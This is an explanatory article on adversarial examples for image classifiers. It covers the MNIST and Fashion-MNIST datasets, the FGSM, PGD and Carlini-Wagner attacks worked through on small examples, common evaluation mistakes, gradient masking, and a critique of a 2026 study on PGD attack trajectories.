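# Adversarial examples on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and what they show about large image models

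## The datasets and what counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Images are the standard case. Suppose a program correctly classifies a clear handwritten 3. An attacker brightens some pixels and darkens others, by amounts calculated for that image and that program, and the program now classifies it as a 7, although people still see a 3. Random noise of the same strength rarely has this effect. Researchers have produced such images for linear classifiers with fewer than ten thousand weights and for a network with about a billion. Adversarial examples interest people in computer security, because spam filters and malware detectors face opponents who adjust their inputs, and people who want to know what a model has learned when it scores well on ordinary tests.

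Many people build their first adversarial example on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or on Fashion-MNIST, its counterpart for clothing. Researchers also first tested many attacks and defences on these datasets. The images are tiny, and a typical model for colour photographs takes in about two hundred times as many numbers per image, so a result on digits may not hold for it.

### The image collections

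MNIST contains 70,000 images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is grayscale and has 28×28 pixels, so it consists of 784 numbers. The files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 (no ink) to 1 (full ink). The handwriting comes from US Census Bureau employees and high-school students. The original scans were pure black and white, and the greys appeared only when MNIST's makers shrank them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, call the images "essentially binary", meaning that a pixel is either ink or no ink. Some defences that work on digits depend on this property.

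In *Fashion-MNIST*, Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) set out to make a harder test than MNIST that existing MNIST code could load unchanged. They took front-view product thumbnails from the clothing retailer Zalando, trimmed them, scaled the longer side to 28 pixels, sharpened and centred them, inverted the brightness and converted them to grey. The format and the 60,000/10,000 split match MNIST. The ten classes are T-shirt/top, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, sandals, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boots. Photographed clothing has more intermediate greys than pen strokes do, and its classes are more alike. Of the standard classifiers they tried, the one that did best on the clothing reached 89.7% there and 97.3% on the digits.

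Two other variants, KMNIST and EMNIST, appear in the literature. KMNIST, introduced in *Deep Learning for Classical Japanese Literature* (Clanuwat, Bober-Irizar and colleagues, 2018), has ten cursive Japanese characters taken from 35 eighteenth-century books, again with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. *EMNIST* (Cohen, Afshar and colleagues, 2017) adds letters by converting all 814,255 characters in the larger handwriting archive behind MNIST to the same 28×28 format.

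The usual collections of natural images (colour photographs of objects and scenes) are CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) describes 60,000 colour pictures of 32×32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 for training. Each pixel needs three numbers (red, green, blue), so each image has 3,072. ImageNet has over 14 million photographs, but robustness research mostly uses the part chosen for an annual contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) documents this part, which has 1,000 categories and photographs from Flickr and other search engines. The photographs vary in size, and networks commonly receive them at 224×224 pixels.

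| Collection | Content | Image | Input numbers | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 28×28 grey | 784 | 10 | 70,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | clothing | 28×28 grey | 784 | 10 | 70,000 |
| KMNIST | cursive Japanese characters | 28×28 grey | 784 | 10 | 70,000 |
| EMNIST, full version | digits and letters | 28×28 grey | 784 | 62 | 814,255 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs | 32×32 colour | 3,072 | 10 | 60,000 |
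| ImageNet challenge, 2012 | photographs | 224×224 colour, as commonly resized | 150,528 | 1,000 | 1,431,167 |

### Classifier, loss and gradient

A classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. An MNIST classifier takes 784 pixel values, computes ten scores, one per digit, and returns the digit with the highest score. Most networks rescale the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The scores depend on the image and on the classifier's weights, which are adjustable numbers. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, multiplies each pixel value by a weight, then adds the products and a constant: g(x) = w·x + b. If the task is only to tell 3s from 7s, the classifier can label an image "3" when the total is positive and "7" when it is negative. A neural network arranges many such sums in layers, with a simple nonlinear function after each layer.

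The loss is a number that measures how badly the classifier does on one image whose correct label is known. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label. If that probability is 0.99, the loss is about 0.01; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss over the training images. To find which way to adjust each weight, the training program computes a slope, which is how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. The list of slopes for all the weights is the gradient.

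An attacker runs the same computation but holds the weights fixed and varies the pixels. For an MNIST image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input has 784 entries, one per pixel. If the entry for some pixel is 2, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02; if the entry is negative, darkening the pixel raises the loss. These predictions hold only for small steps, because a neural network's gradient changes as the image changes. In a linear classifier, g has the same gradient, w, for every image.

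### The two papers of 2013

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than the phrase "adversarial example". In *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli trace the field to work by Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and object to histories that begin in 2014. Two papers from 2013 introduced gradients and images to the field.

In the computer security paper *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (first published in 2013, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues mainly wanted to attack detectors of malicious PDF files, but they used MNIST to show the attack's effect in pictures. They trained a linear classifier on 100 images to separate 3s from 7s, then changed a 3 step by step down the gradient of the classifier's score. Each step changed the pixels by ten grey levels in total, up to an overall limit of 5,000, which is about the same as turning twenty pixels from black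 to white. The classifier switched to "7" before the changes reached that limit. Even after 500 steps, the picture looked only faintly like a 7.

In Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiments, the attacker could only add keywords to a file, and five to ten additions almost always got a malicious file past a linear detector. Neural networks seemed much harder to fool, but this was because their score was nearly flat away from the boundary between the classes, so the attack had no slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term to the attack that made each file look more like legitimate ones, it became much more successful against neural networks. This is an early case of what researchers now call gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless to the attacker although adversarial examples still exist.

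The other paper gave the phenomenon its name. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, expected a good image network to tolerate tiny changes, since tiny changes do not turn one object into another. They tested this by looking for the smallest perturbation r that makes a network f assign a chosen wrong label l to an image x:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

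An image's closest misclassified neighbour can't feasibly be computed exactly for a neural network, but an approximation was enough. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports a close, misclassified neighbour for every image tried, in every network studied. The networks included several small ones for MNIST; AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest; and a network of about a billion weights trained on ten million YouTube images. The paper also shows altered photographs, all of which AlexNet labelled "ostrich".

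Large image models were vulnerable to adversarial examples from the start, apparently more so than small MNIST networks. Szegedy and colleagues measured the size of a perturbation as the root-mean-square change per pixel. Perturbations of 0.058 and 0.065 reduced the accuracy of two small MNIST networks to zero, while the AlexNet examples averaged 0.0065, about a tenth of that. The comparison is rough because the AlexNet figure comes from 64 images and the MNIST networks, unlike AlexNet, were not convolutional, but the gap is large enough to allow for some imprecision.

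The size of the perturbations alone did not explain the errors. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than the adversarial perturbations, caused no errors in the same two MNIST networks. Even when stronger noise made the digits hardly readable, accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial images made for one network also fooled others, an effect known as transfer. Images made to fool the larger network caused a 20.3% error rate in the smaller one, and those made to fool the smaller network caused a 6.6% error rate in the larger one. Transfer also occurred between networks trained on entirely separate halves of the training set.

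### The definition, and its weak point

Let x be an image, y its true class, f the classifier and δ the perturbation, with one number for each input value. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if f(x) = y, f(x + δ) ≠ y, the size of δ is at most ε (the budget), all pixels of x + δ stay between 0 and 1, and the true class of x + δ is still y. Szegedy and colleagues fixed no budget and searched for the smallest δ that changes the predicted class. Later papers mostly fix ε and test whether any δ within that budget changes it.

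No formula can check that the true class is still y. In one version of their digit experiment, Biggio and colleagues pulled the altered 3 towards typical 7s, and the result looked like a mixture of both digits. If a person would hesitate over such an image, it is unclear whether the classifier has made a mistake. Researchers therefore choose a budget so small that no perturbation within it could plausibly change the class, and then assume that the class stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues give a principled lower end for this budget. An 8-bit image discards all differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to them. They accept far larger changes on digits, where a pixel represents ink or no ink.

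The assumption that people can still recognize an altered image is weaker for clothes than for digits. Clanuwat and colleagues cite a human accuracy of only 83.5% on unaltered Fashion-MNIST images, because shirts, T-shirts and coats look so similar at 28×28 pixels. The labels in the dataset still provide a fixed reference for scoring an attack.

### Three ways to measure a perturbation

The size of δ depends on the distance measure used. Suppose an attacker changes four pixels of an MNIST digit by +0.4, −0.2, +0.2 and −0.1 and leaves the other 780 unchanged.

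- The L∞ distance is the largest change to any pixel, here 0.4.
- The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change: √(0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01) = √0.25 = 0.5.
- The L0 distance is the number of pixels changed, here 4.

(Biggio and colleagues used yet another, L1, which adds up the absolute changes and comes to 0.9 here.)

If the attacker instead shifts all 784 pixels by 0.1, the L∞ distance drops to 0.1, a quarter of what it was, but the L2 distance rises to 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 and the L0 distance to 784. Whether this perturbation is smaller than the four-pixel one depends on the distance used, so a claim that a model is "robust at 0.3" is meaningless unless the distance is specified. L2 length also depends on the number of inputs. The same shift of 0.1 everywhere has an L2 length of about 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image and about 39 on a 224×224 photograph, so L2 budgets for different collections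 are not directly comparable. Multiplying the root-mean-square figures above for the MNIST networks, 0.058 and 0.065, by √784 = 28 gives L2 lengths of about 1.6 and 1.8.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because it has to produce one particular wrong label, as with the ostriches. The difference is bigger on ImageNet than on MNIST because many of ImageNet's thousand categories look alike, and an untargeted attack may only swap a label for a similar one.

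Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker has neither. Biggio and colleagues tested both situations, which they called perfect and limited knowledge. Their limited attacker knew what type of classifier the target was, but did not have the trained model or its training data. This attacker gathered 100 files, had the target label them, trained a substitute classifier on them and attacked the substitute. When the attack did not also pull its examples towards legitimate files, this worked almost as well as full access. Research shifted from white-box towards black-box settings over the following decade, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024). White-box attacks are still the stricter test of a defence, since an attacker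 with the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can.

The usual score for a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. If a model gets 9,900 of 10,000 digits right and an attack then makes it misclassify 7,400 of those, its ordinary accuracy is 99% and its robust accuracy is 25%. This score is an upper bound on the model's true robustness within that budget, because a better attack might succeed on more images and we can't prove that an attack has found every adversarial example just by running it. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. It counts only the correctly classified images for which someone has proved that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer, so it may leave out images that are safe but lack a proof.

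### Why digits became the testbed

Researchers use MNIST largely because it is convenient. Xiao and colleagues attribute its popularity to its small size, which lets researchers test ideas quickly, and to the common software libraries that load it ready-made. Cohen and colleagues add that the task is easy to understand and the file format is simple. The 60,000 training images amount to 47 million numbers. The ImageNet contest has roughly 1.2 million training images, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and at 224×224 pixels these amount to nearly four thousand times as many numbers. A small digit classifier trains in minutes, and attacks on it run on a laptop. Speed matters even more in robustness research, because adversarial training, a common defence, involves attacking the model repeatedly while it learns. The 3-versus-7 attack also became a teaching example early on.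 *AdversariaLib* (2016), an open-source attack library, includes it as a ready-to-run script.

Some questions about small models can also be answered exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues note that for a linear classifier with two classes, a one-line formula gives the most damaging perturbation within an L∞ bound. For a small neural network, a solver can sometimes check all the cases and either find an adversarial example or prove that none exists. The computation grows so fast with the size of the network that this method soon becomes impractical. Where it is practical, researchers can compare an attack's results with the exact answer instead of with the results of other attacks.

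MNIST is often criticized as too easy. By 2017, several groups had passed 99.7% accuracy, a level at which Cohen and colleagues begin to doubt the labels themselves. They regard the dataset more as a way to check that a system works than as a challenge. This easiness is useful for studying adversarial examples. A good digit classifier makes almost no mistakes on unaltered images, so when its accuracy collapses under attack, the attack caused nearly all of the errors.

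## How gradient attacks work on a single digit

An attacker who has a digit classifier's weights can compute the gradient of the loss for all 784 pixels with one forward and one backward pass through the network. The best-known white-box attacks differ in how they use that gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps within the same limit on the size of the change. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit and searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.

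### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Let J be the loss and g its gradient at the image x, with one entry gᵢ per pixel. For a small perturbation δ,

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g₇₈₄δ₇₈₄.

Under an L∞ budget, each δᵢ may take any value between −ε and ε regardless of what the other pixels do, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when the pixel moves by the full ε, upwards if gᵢ is positive and downwards if it is negative. For the whole image this gives

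δ = ε · sign(g),

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this formula and gave the method its name. After adding δ, the attacker clips the image, which means setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the wanted wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

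FGSM ignores how steep each slope is. A pixel with a slope of 0.001 changes as much as one with a slope of 2, because changing an extra pixel by the same amount doesn't increase the L∞ distance.

A model with four pixels is small enough to work through by hand. Take a logistic model, which is a linear classifier whose score s becomes the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) of the positive class. Let w = (2, −1, 3, −2), b = −0.8 and x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5), and let the true class be positive. The score is

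1.2 − 0.4 + 1.5 − 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.5,

so the model is right, with a probability of 0.62 and a loss of 0.47. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − 0.62)·w, or about (−0.76, 0.38, −1.13, 0.76). Only its signs matter. With ε = 0.1, FGSM darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the other two, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6). The new score is

1.0 − 0.5 + 1.2 − 1.2 − 0.8 = −0.3.

The score has fallen by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.8, and the class has flipped. Any ε above 0.5/8 = 0.0625 would have flipped it. Random changes of the same size work much less often. Of the sixteen ways to move each of the four pixels up or down by 0.1, only two flip the class.

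The approximation predicts a loss of 0.78 after the step, but the actual loss is 0.85 because the approximation treats a curved loss as a straight line. FGSM still finds the best possible perturbation here. The score is exactly linear in the pixels, and the loss rises whenever the score falls, so the perturbation that lowers the score most also raises the loss most.

Goodfellow and colleagues did the same with real digits, training a logistic model to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of them wrong, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. Because the gradient of a linear score is the same for every image, the attack adds one fixed pattern to all the 3s and the reverse pattern to all the 7s, apart from clipping. That pattern is the sign of the weights, and to a person it looks unrelated to 3s or 7s. No other L∞ attack with the same budget can do better against this model, so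 its true robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 is the remaining 1%.

The result is less conclusive for a neural network, because a single step may miss some adversarial examples. At the same ε, Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network (built from piecewise linear units) misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Some of the 10.6% it still got right may also have adversarial examples.

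### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

A neural network's gradient changes as the image changes, so the signs that FGSM computes at the original digit may be wrong halfway through the step. The obvious remedy is to take a smaller step and compute the gradient again. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard test. PGD under an L∞ budget runs as follows:

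1. Add to each pixel a random number between −ε and ε, so that the search starts somewhere inside the budget and not at the original image.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project back into the budget: if a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, set it to the nearest value that is allowed.
4. Clip all pixels to the range from 0 to 1.
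5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. Then restart from a new random point, and count the image as fooled if any of the runs fools the model.

For a pixel with an original value of 0.05 and a budget of 0.1, projection allows values from −0.05 to 0.15, and clipping narrows the range to between 0 and 0.15. On a linear model, PGD reaches the same image as FGSM if it takes enough steps, because the signs of the gradient never change.

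Mądry and colleagues measured how much the extra steps matter. Using ε = 0.3 and α = 0.01, they attacked an MNIST network they had trained to resist attacks. The network classified 98.8% of the unaltered test digits correctly.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
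| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Accuracy falls by 6.3 points from the first row to the last, or about 630 of the 10,000 test digits. For those digits, FGSM misses adversarial examples that exist within the budget. On an ordinary network of the same design, FGSM alone cut accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, so a stronger attack could lower it by at most another 6.4 points.

To see where successful perturbations lie, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points within the budget would be, but their final losses were very similar. Some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image (their inner product with it was negative). FGSM cannot produce such a perturbation, since it always moves with that gradient.

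Because the final losses were similar, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much better perturbations than PGD. They acknowledged that there might still be isolated points with much higher loss that gradient steps rarely reach.

### The smallest change: the Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD test whether some perturbation within a given budget works. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, asked how small a perturbation can be and still produce a chosen wrong label t. Szegedy and colleagues had posed the same problem in 2013. The difficulty is the condition that the label must equal t, because a label jumps from one value to another and has no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a quantity that changes smoothly, and their L2 attack solves

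minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max of Zᵢ(x′) over i ≠ t, minus Zₜ(x′); −κ ).

The Zᵢ are the logits, the network's scores before it rescales them into probabilities. The difference in the formula measures how far label t trails the highest-scoring other label, so it is negative once t is ahead. κ sets how large t's lead must be before the attack stops increasing it. With κ = 0, the network only just classifies the altered image as t, while a larger κ makes it do so with more confidence.

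The constant c sets the balance between the two goals. If c is too small, the search leaves the digit almost as it was, and the label doesn't change. If c is too large, the search puts too much weight on the new label and changes the digit more than necessary. In a trial on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but made needlessly large changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a form of binary search to find the smallest c that works. They raise c after a failure, lower it after a success, and narrow the interval each time.

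For each c, the attack adjusts the image by gradient descent, using the Adam optimiser. It writes each pixel as ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1) and adjusts wᵢ, which keeps the pixel in the valid range between 0 and 1. If the loss clipped pixels instead, its slope would be zero for any pixel pushed past the limit, and that pixel might never come back. The attack also tries several random starting points near the original image. At the end, it rounds each pixel to one of the 256 brightness levels an image file can store. If rounding undoes the change of label, the attack adjusts pixels one at a time to change the label again.

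The attack worked much better with logits than with probabilities. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f on MNIST, including one that used the same difference as above, but between probabilities. With a randomly chosen target label, that version succeeded on 44% of the images, against 100% for the logit version. With the hardest target for each image, the figures were 18% and 100%.

For example, suppose the correct label has a score of 15, label t has a score of 1 and the others are negligible. The probability of t is then about 0.0000008. If the attacker raises the score of t by 1, the gap between the scores shrinks from 14 to 13, which is clear progress, but the probability rises by only 0.0000014. For a loss that depends on probabilities in this way, Carlini and Wagner measured an average slope of 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial one, which is about half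 a million times steeper. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the adversarial image.

In the four-pixel model, this kind of search can find a smaller perturbation than FGSM does. With ε = 0.1, the FGSM perturbation has an L2 length of 0.2, while the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary has a length of 0.5/√18 ≈ 0.118. This shortest perturbation is proportional to the weights, so it changes the third pixel most and the second least. DeepFool, an earlier attack that Carlini and Wagner describe, applies this linear solution to a neural network repeatedly until the label changes. If only the number of changed pixels counts, darkening the third pixel by slightly more than 0.167 is enough.

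Carlini and Wagner built separate attacks for L∞ and L0 because neither distance suits gradient descent. The L∞ distance depends only on the pixel that changed most, so its gradient contains no information about the others. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes the L∞ version as lowering a threshold on the pixel changes until no solution remains. The L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixels that matter least, until too few are free for the attack to succeed.

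The Carlini-Wagner attack finds a distance for each image, while FGSM only tests whether a perturbation of one size, ε, changes the classification. The Carlini-Wagner attack can also target any label, but it takes far more computation. In their comparison of loss functions, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c per attack and took 10,000 gradient steps for each, for a total of 200,000 gradients, compared with one for FGSM.

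For a fixed budget, the logit loss doesn't always produce a stronger attack than the ordinary loss. When Mądry and colleagues used it in a 40-step PGD attack on their robust MNIST network, the network's accuracy was 94.0%, slightly higher than the 93.2% with the ordinary loss.

### A standard exercise

Many students first meet FGSM through *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), the official tutorial for the software library PyTorch. The tutorial takes a small convolutional network already trained on MNIST, applies FGSM to each correctly classified test digit and prints the accuracy at seven perturbation budgets. Digits the network misclassifies before the attack count as errors at every budget.

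| ε | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.7% | 96.3% | 90.6% | 77.9% | 55.8% | 32.5% | 16.5% |

In the accompanying text, Inkawhich writes that accuracy reaches the level of random guessing between ε = 0.25 and ε = 0.3. Random guessing among ten classes would be 10% accurate, but the printed accuracies at those two values are 32.5% and 16.5%. An attack can also take accuracy below 10%, even to zero, because it pushes every image away from its correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues' simplest ten-digit classifier got only 0.1% of digits right at ε = 0.25.

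The curve also describes only one network under one attack. FGSM at ε = 0.3 reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' ordinary network to 6.4%, compared with 16.5% for the tutorial's network, so even under the same attack, accuracy depends on the model and its training.

Another exercise is the 3-versus-7 script in the AdversariaLib library, which runs the older attack by Biggio and colleagues in many small steps against a linear classifier. Its user can watch one digit change gradually, but doesn't see how a network's gradient shifts along the way. Mądry and colleagues published their code and robust networks and challenged the public to break them. This is a harder exercise, and a better one for learning to evaluate a defence, because the MNIST network looks almost as accurate under a single FGSM step as it does without an attack.

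### Three common mistakes

The first easy mistake in the tutorial involves the pixel scale. The loading code subtracts the average brightness of MNIST, 0.1307, from each pixel and divides by the standard deviation, 0.3081, so the network receives black as −0.42 and white as 2.82 instead of 0 and 1. Inkawhich's code converts each image back to the 0–1 scale, adds the perturbation, clips the result to that scale, and normalises it again. It can use the gradient from the normalised image unchanged because dividing by a positive number doesn't change any signs.

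A student who leaves out the conversion makes two errors, one that makes the network look more robust than it is and one that makes it look less robust. The first is that a step of 0.3 in normalised units is only 0.3 × 0.3081 = 0.09 on the pixel scale. In the tutorial's table, the network still classifies over 90% of digits correctly at that budget, so the student would report it as very robust at "0.3". The second is clipping normalised values to the range from 0 to 1, which turns black into a dark grey of 0.13 and white into a medium grey of 0.44. Some pixels therefore change by 0.56 before the attack, and part of the drop in accuracy comes from the loss of contrast. The student can catch both errors by converting the image back after the attack and measuring the largest difference from the original, which should never exceed ε.

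Published figures can be misread in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues report an 87% error rate on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, but they had preprocessed the images to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this ε is not a tenth of the pixel range.

The second mistake is to run PGD with too few steps. A pixel can move at most the number of steps times α, and crossing the whole allowed range takes 2ε. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01, which let a pixel move up to 0.4. A mid-grey pixel might need 0.6 at ε = 0.3, but most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white and have a range of only about 0.3. With ten such steps, a pixel could move only 0.1 from its random starting point, and most of the perturbation would be random noise.

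The right number of steps depends on the model. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used between 100 and 10,000 steps, as many as each attack needed to converge. A practical rule is to double the steps and the restarts until the model's accuracy under attack stops falling.

The third mistake is to treat a model's accuracy under FGSM as its robustness. That accuracy is only an upper bound on robustness, and for some models the bound is very loose. When Mądry and colleagues trained MNIST networks on FGSM examples with a large ε, the networks learned to classify that narrow set of images but had no resistance to PGD.

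Even a strong attack can make a defence look better than it is if the attacker doesn't adapt to that defence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner rebuilt a defence by Grosse and colleagues, which gives the network an extra output class for adversarial examples. On MNIST, the defence detected FGSM examples almost perfectly and caught 98.5% of the Carlini-Wagner examples made against the undefended network. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 distance they needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

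### Gradient masking

All these attacks need a gradient they can follow toward an adversarial example. When a model masks its gradients, as Biggio and colleagues' neural networks for PDF files did, FGSM and PGD fail, which makes the model look robust even if it isn't.

The four-pixel model does this if a thresholding step in front of it turns every pixel of 0.5 or more into 1 and every other pixel into 0. The image (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5) becomes (1, 0, 1, 1), with a score of 2.2. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the thresholded image, so the computed gradient is zero. FGSM multiplies ε by the sign of zero, which leaves the image unchanged, and the model appears safe. But the earlier perturbation still works. It changes the image to (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6), which the thresholding step turns into (1, 1, 0, 1), with a score of −1.8. An attacker can find this perturbation by computing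 the gradient as if the thresholding step were not there.

Athalye and colleagues developed this trick into a general method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The attacker leaves the forward pass unchanged, but in the backward pass replaces the step that blocks the gradient with a smooth function that behaves similarly. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack usually takes more steps.

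A network can also mask its gradients without any added step. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first one, and earlier attacks succeeded against it only 0.5% of the time, compared with 95% without distillation. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner traced this to very large logits. If the correct label's logit leads by 130, its probability differs from 1 by less than 10⁻⁵⁶. 32-bit arithmetic rounds that difference to zero, so the loss and its gradient become exactly zero. Carlini and Wagner scaled the logits down before computing the gradient and made two other small changes to a standard attack. They could then make the network assign a chosen wrong label to 96.4% of MNIST digits by changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels, or about 37 of the 784.

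Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways a defence's design can spoil the gradient. Some defences make it wrong or nonexistent, as thresholding does. Others change the image or the network at random, so a gradient computed on one run doesn't fit the next, and the attacker has to average over many random draws. A third group passes the image through a long chain of computations in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit. Against these defences, the attacker rewrites the problem in other variables so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the chain.

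The three researchers examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on spoiling the gradients that attackers use, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partially.

They also list five warning signs that an evaluation suffers from masked gradients:

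- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack ought to be stronger, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't reach 100% success.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries per image, finds adversarial examples within the budget where the gradient attack finds none.
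- A much larger budget doesn't bring much more success.

The third sign is easy to apply. If each pixel may change by more than 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey that contains no information about the digit. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that tested only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which can't be genuine robustness.

Mądry and colleagues' published MNIST tests could have revealed any of the first three kinds of contradiction, but the results show none of them. More steps and more restarts always lowered the accuracy, and the best attack transferred from another network left accuracy at 95.4%, well above the 89.3% left by the white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues, who tried to break the CIFAR-10 version, also concluded that this kind of training doesn't mask gradients.

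Any of these signs is good evidence that the attack has failed, but their absence doesn't prove that it has worked, and Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case. Researchers nevertheless began to treat passing the checks as sufficient proof. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that passes all five checks even though its apparent robustness comes mainly from masked gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) objects that such tests mostly give a yes or no, when masking comes in degrees. It proposes several measures of how strongly a network masks its gradients, which take little compute and would also allow comparisons between networks.

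### Following PGD step by step

Another way to look for problems is to record what happens during an attack as well as its result. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, August 2026) tested whether such records show how robust a model is. Durgule trained three versions of a small network with two convolutional layers on Fashion-MNIST. One was trained on ordinary images, and the other two on a mixture of ordinary and PGD-altered images, one with ε = 0.1 and the other with ε = 0.2. The attack took 20 steps of ε/4 from a random start. For the accuracy figures, Durgule used three starts per image and kept the worst result.

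| Training | No attack | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With attacks at 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| With attacks at 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The ordinary network got none of the 10,000 test images right under attack. For each model, Durgule tracked a single PGD run on each of 3,000 correctly classified images, recording the loss at every step, the agreement between successive gradients, and the step at which the label first changed.

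The two robust models had nearly the same average loss curves, with final values 0.052 apart, but their gradients changed direction by very different amounts. At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) was 0.76 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. The model trained at 0.1 was less robust despite its steadier gradients, which is evidence against treating smooth attack paths as a sign of robustness.

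Durgule concludes that models with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness, and that the step at which a model fails shows the difference. But the published loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two models' robust accuracies differ by just 2.3 points, and Durgule compares them with the 60-point gap at ε = 0.2. Models that perform similarly would be expected to have similar curves. The claim about failure steps has the same problem. The accuracy figures imply that about 85% of the images the first model classifies correctly survive the attack at 0.1, compared with about 89% for the second, so there is little difference for the failure steps to show. A fair test would use the curves from the attacks at 0.2, which Durgule recorded but doesn't present.

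The accuracy table is the more useful result. At ε = 0.1, the model trained at that budget is about as accurate as the other model, but at ε = 0.2 its accuracy collapses. Testing both models only at ε = 0.1 would miss nearly all of the difference between them.

### From one budget to a whole curve

Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation, like Carlini and Wagner's, don't require choosing a single ε. Once the attack has returned a distance for every image, the share of images whose distance is larger than a given ε is an upper bound on robust accuracy at that ε. One run therefore gives an upper bound for the whole curve of accuracy against ε.

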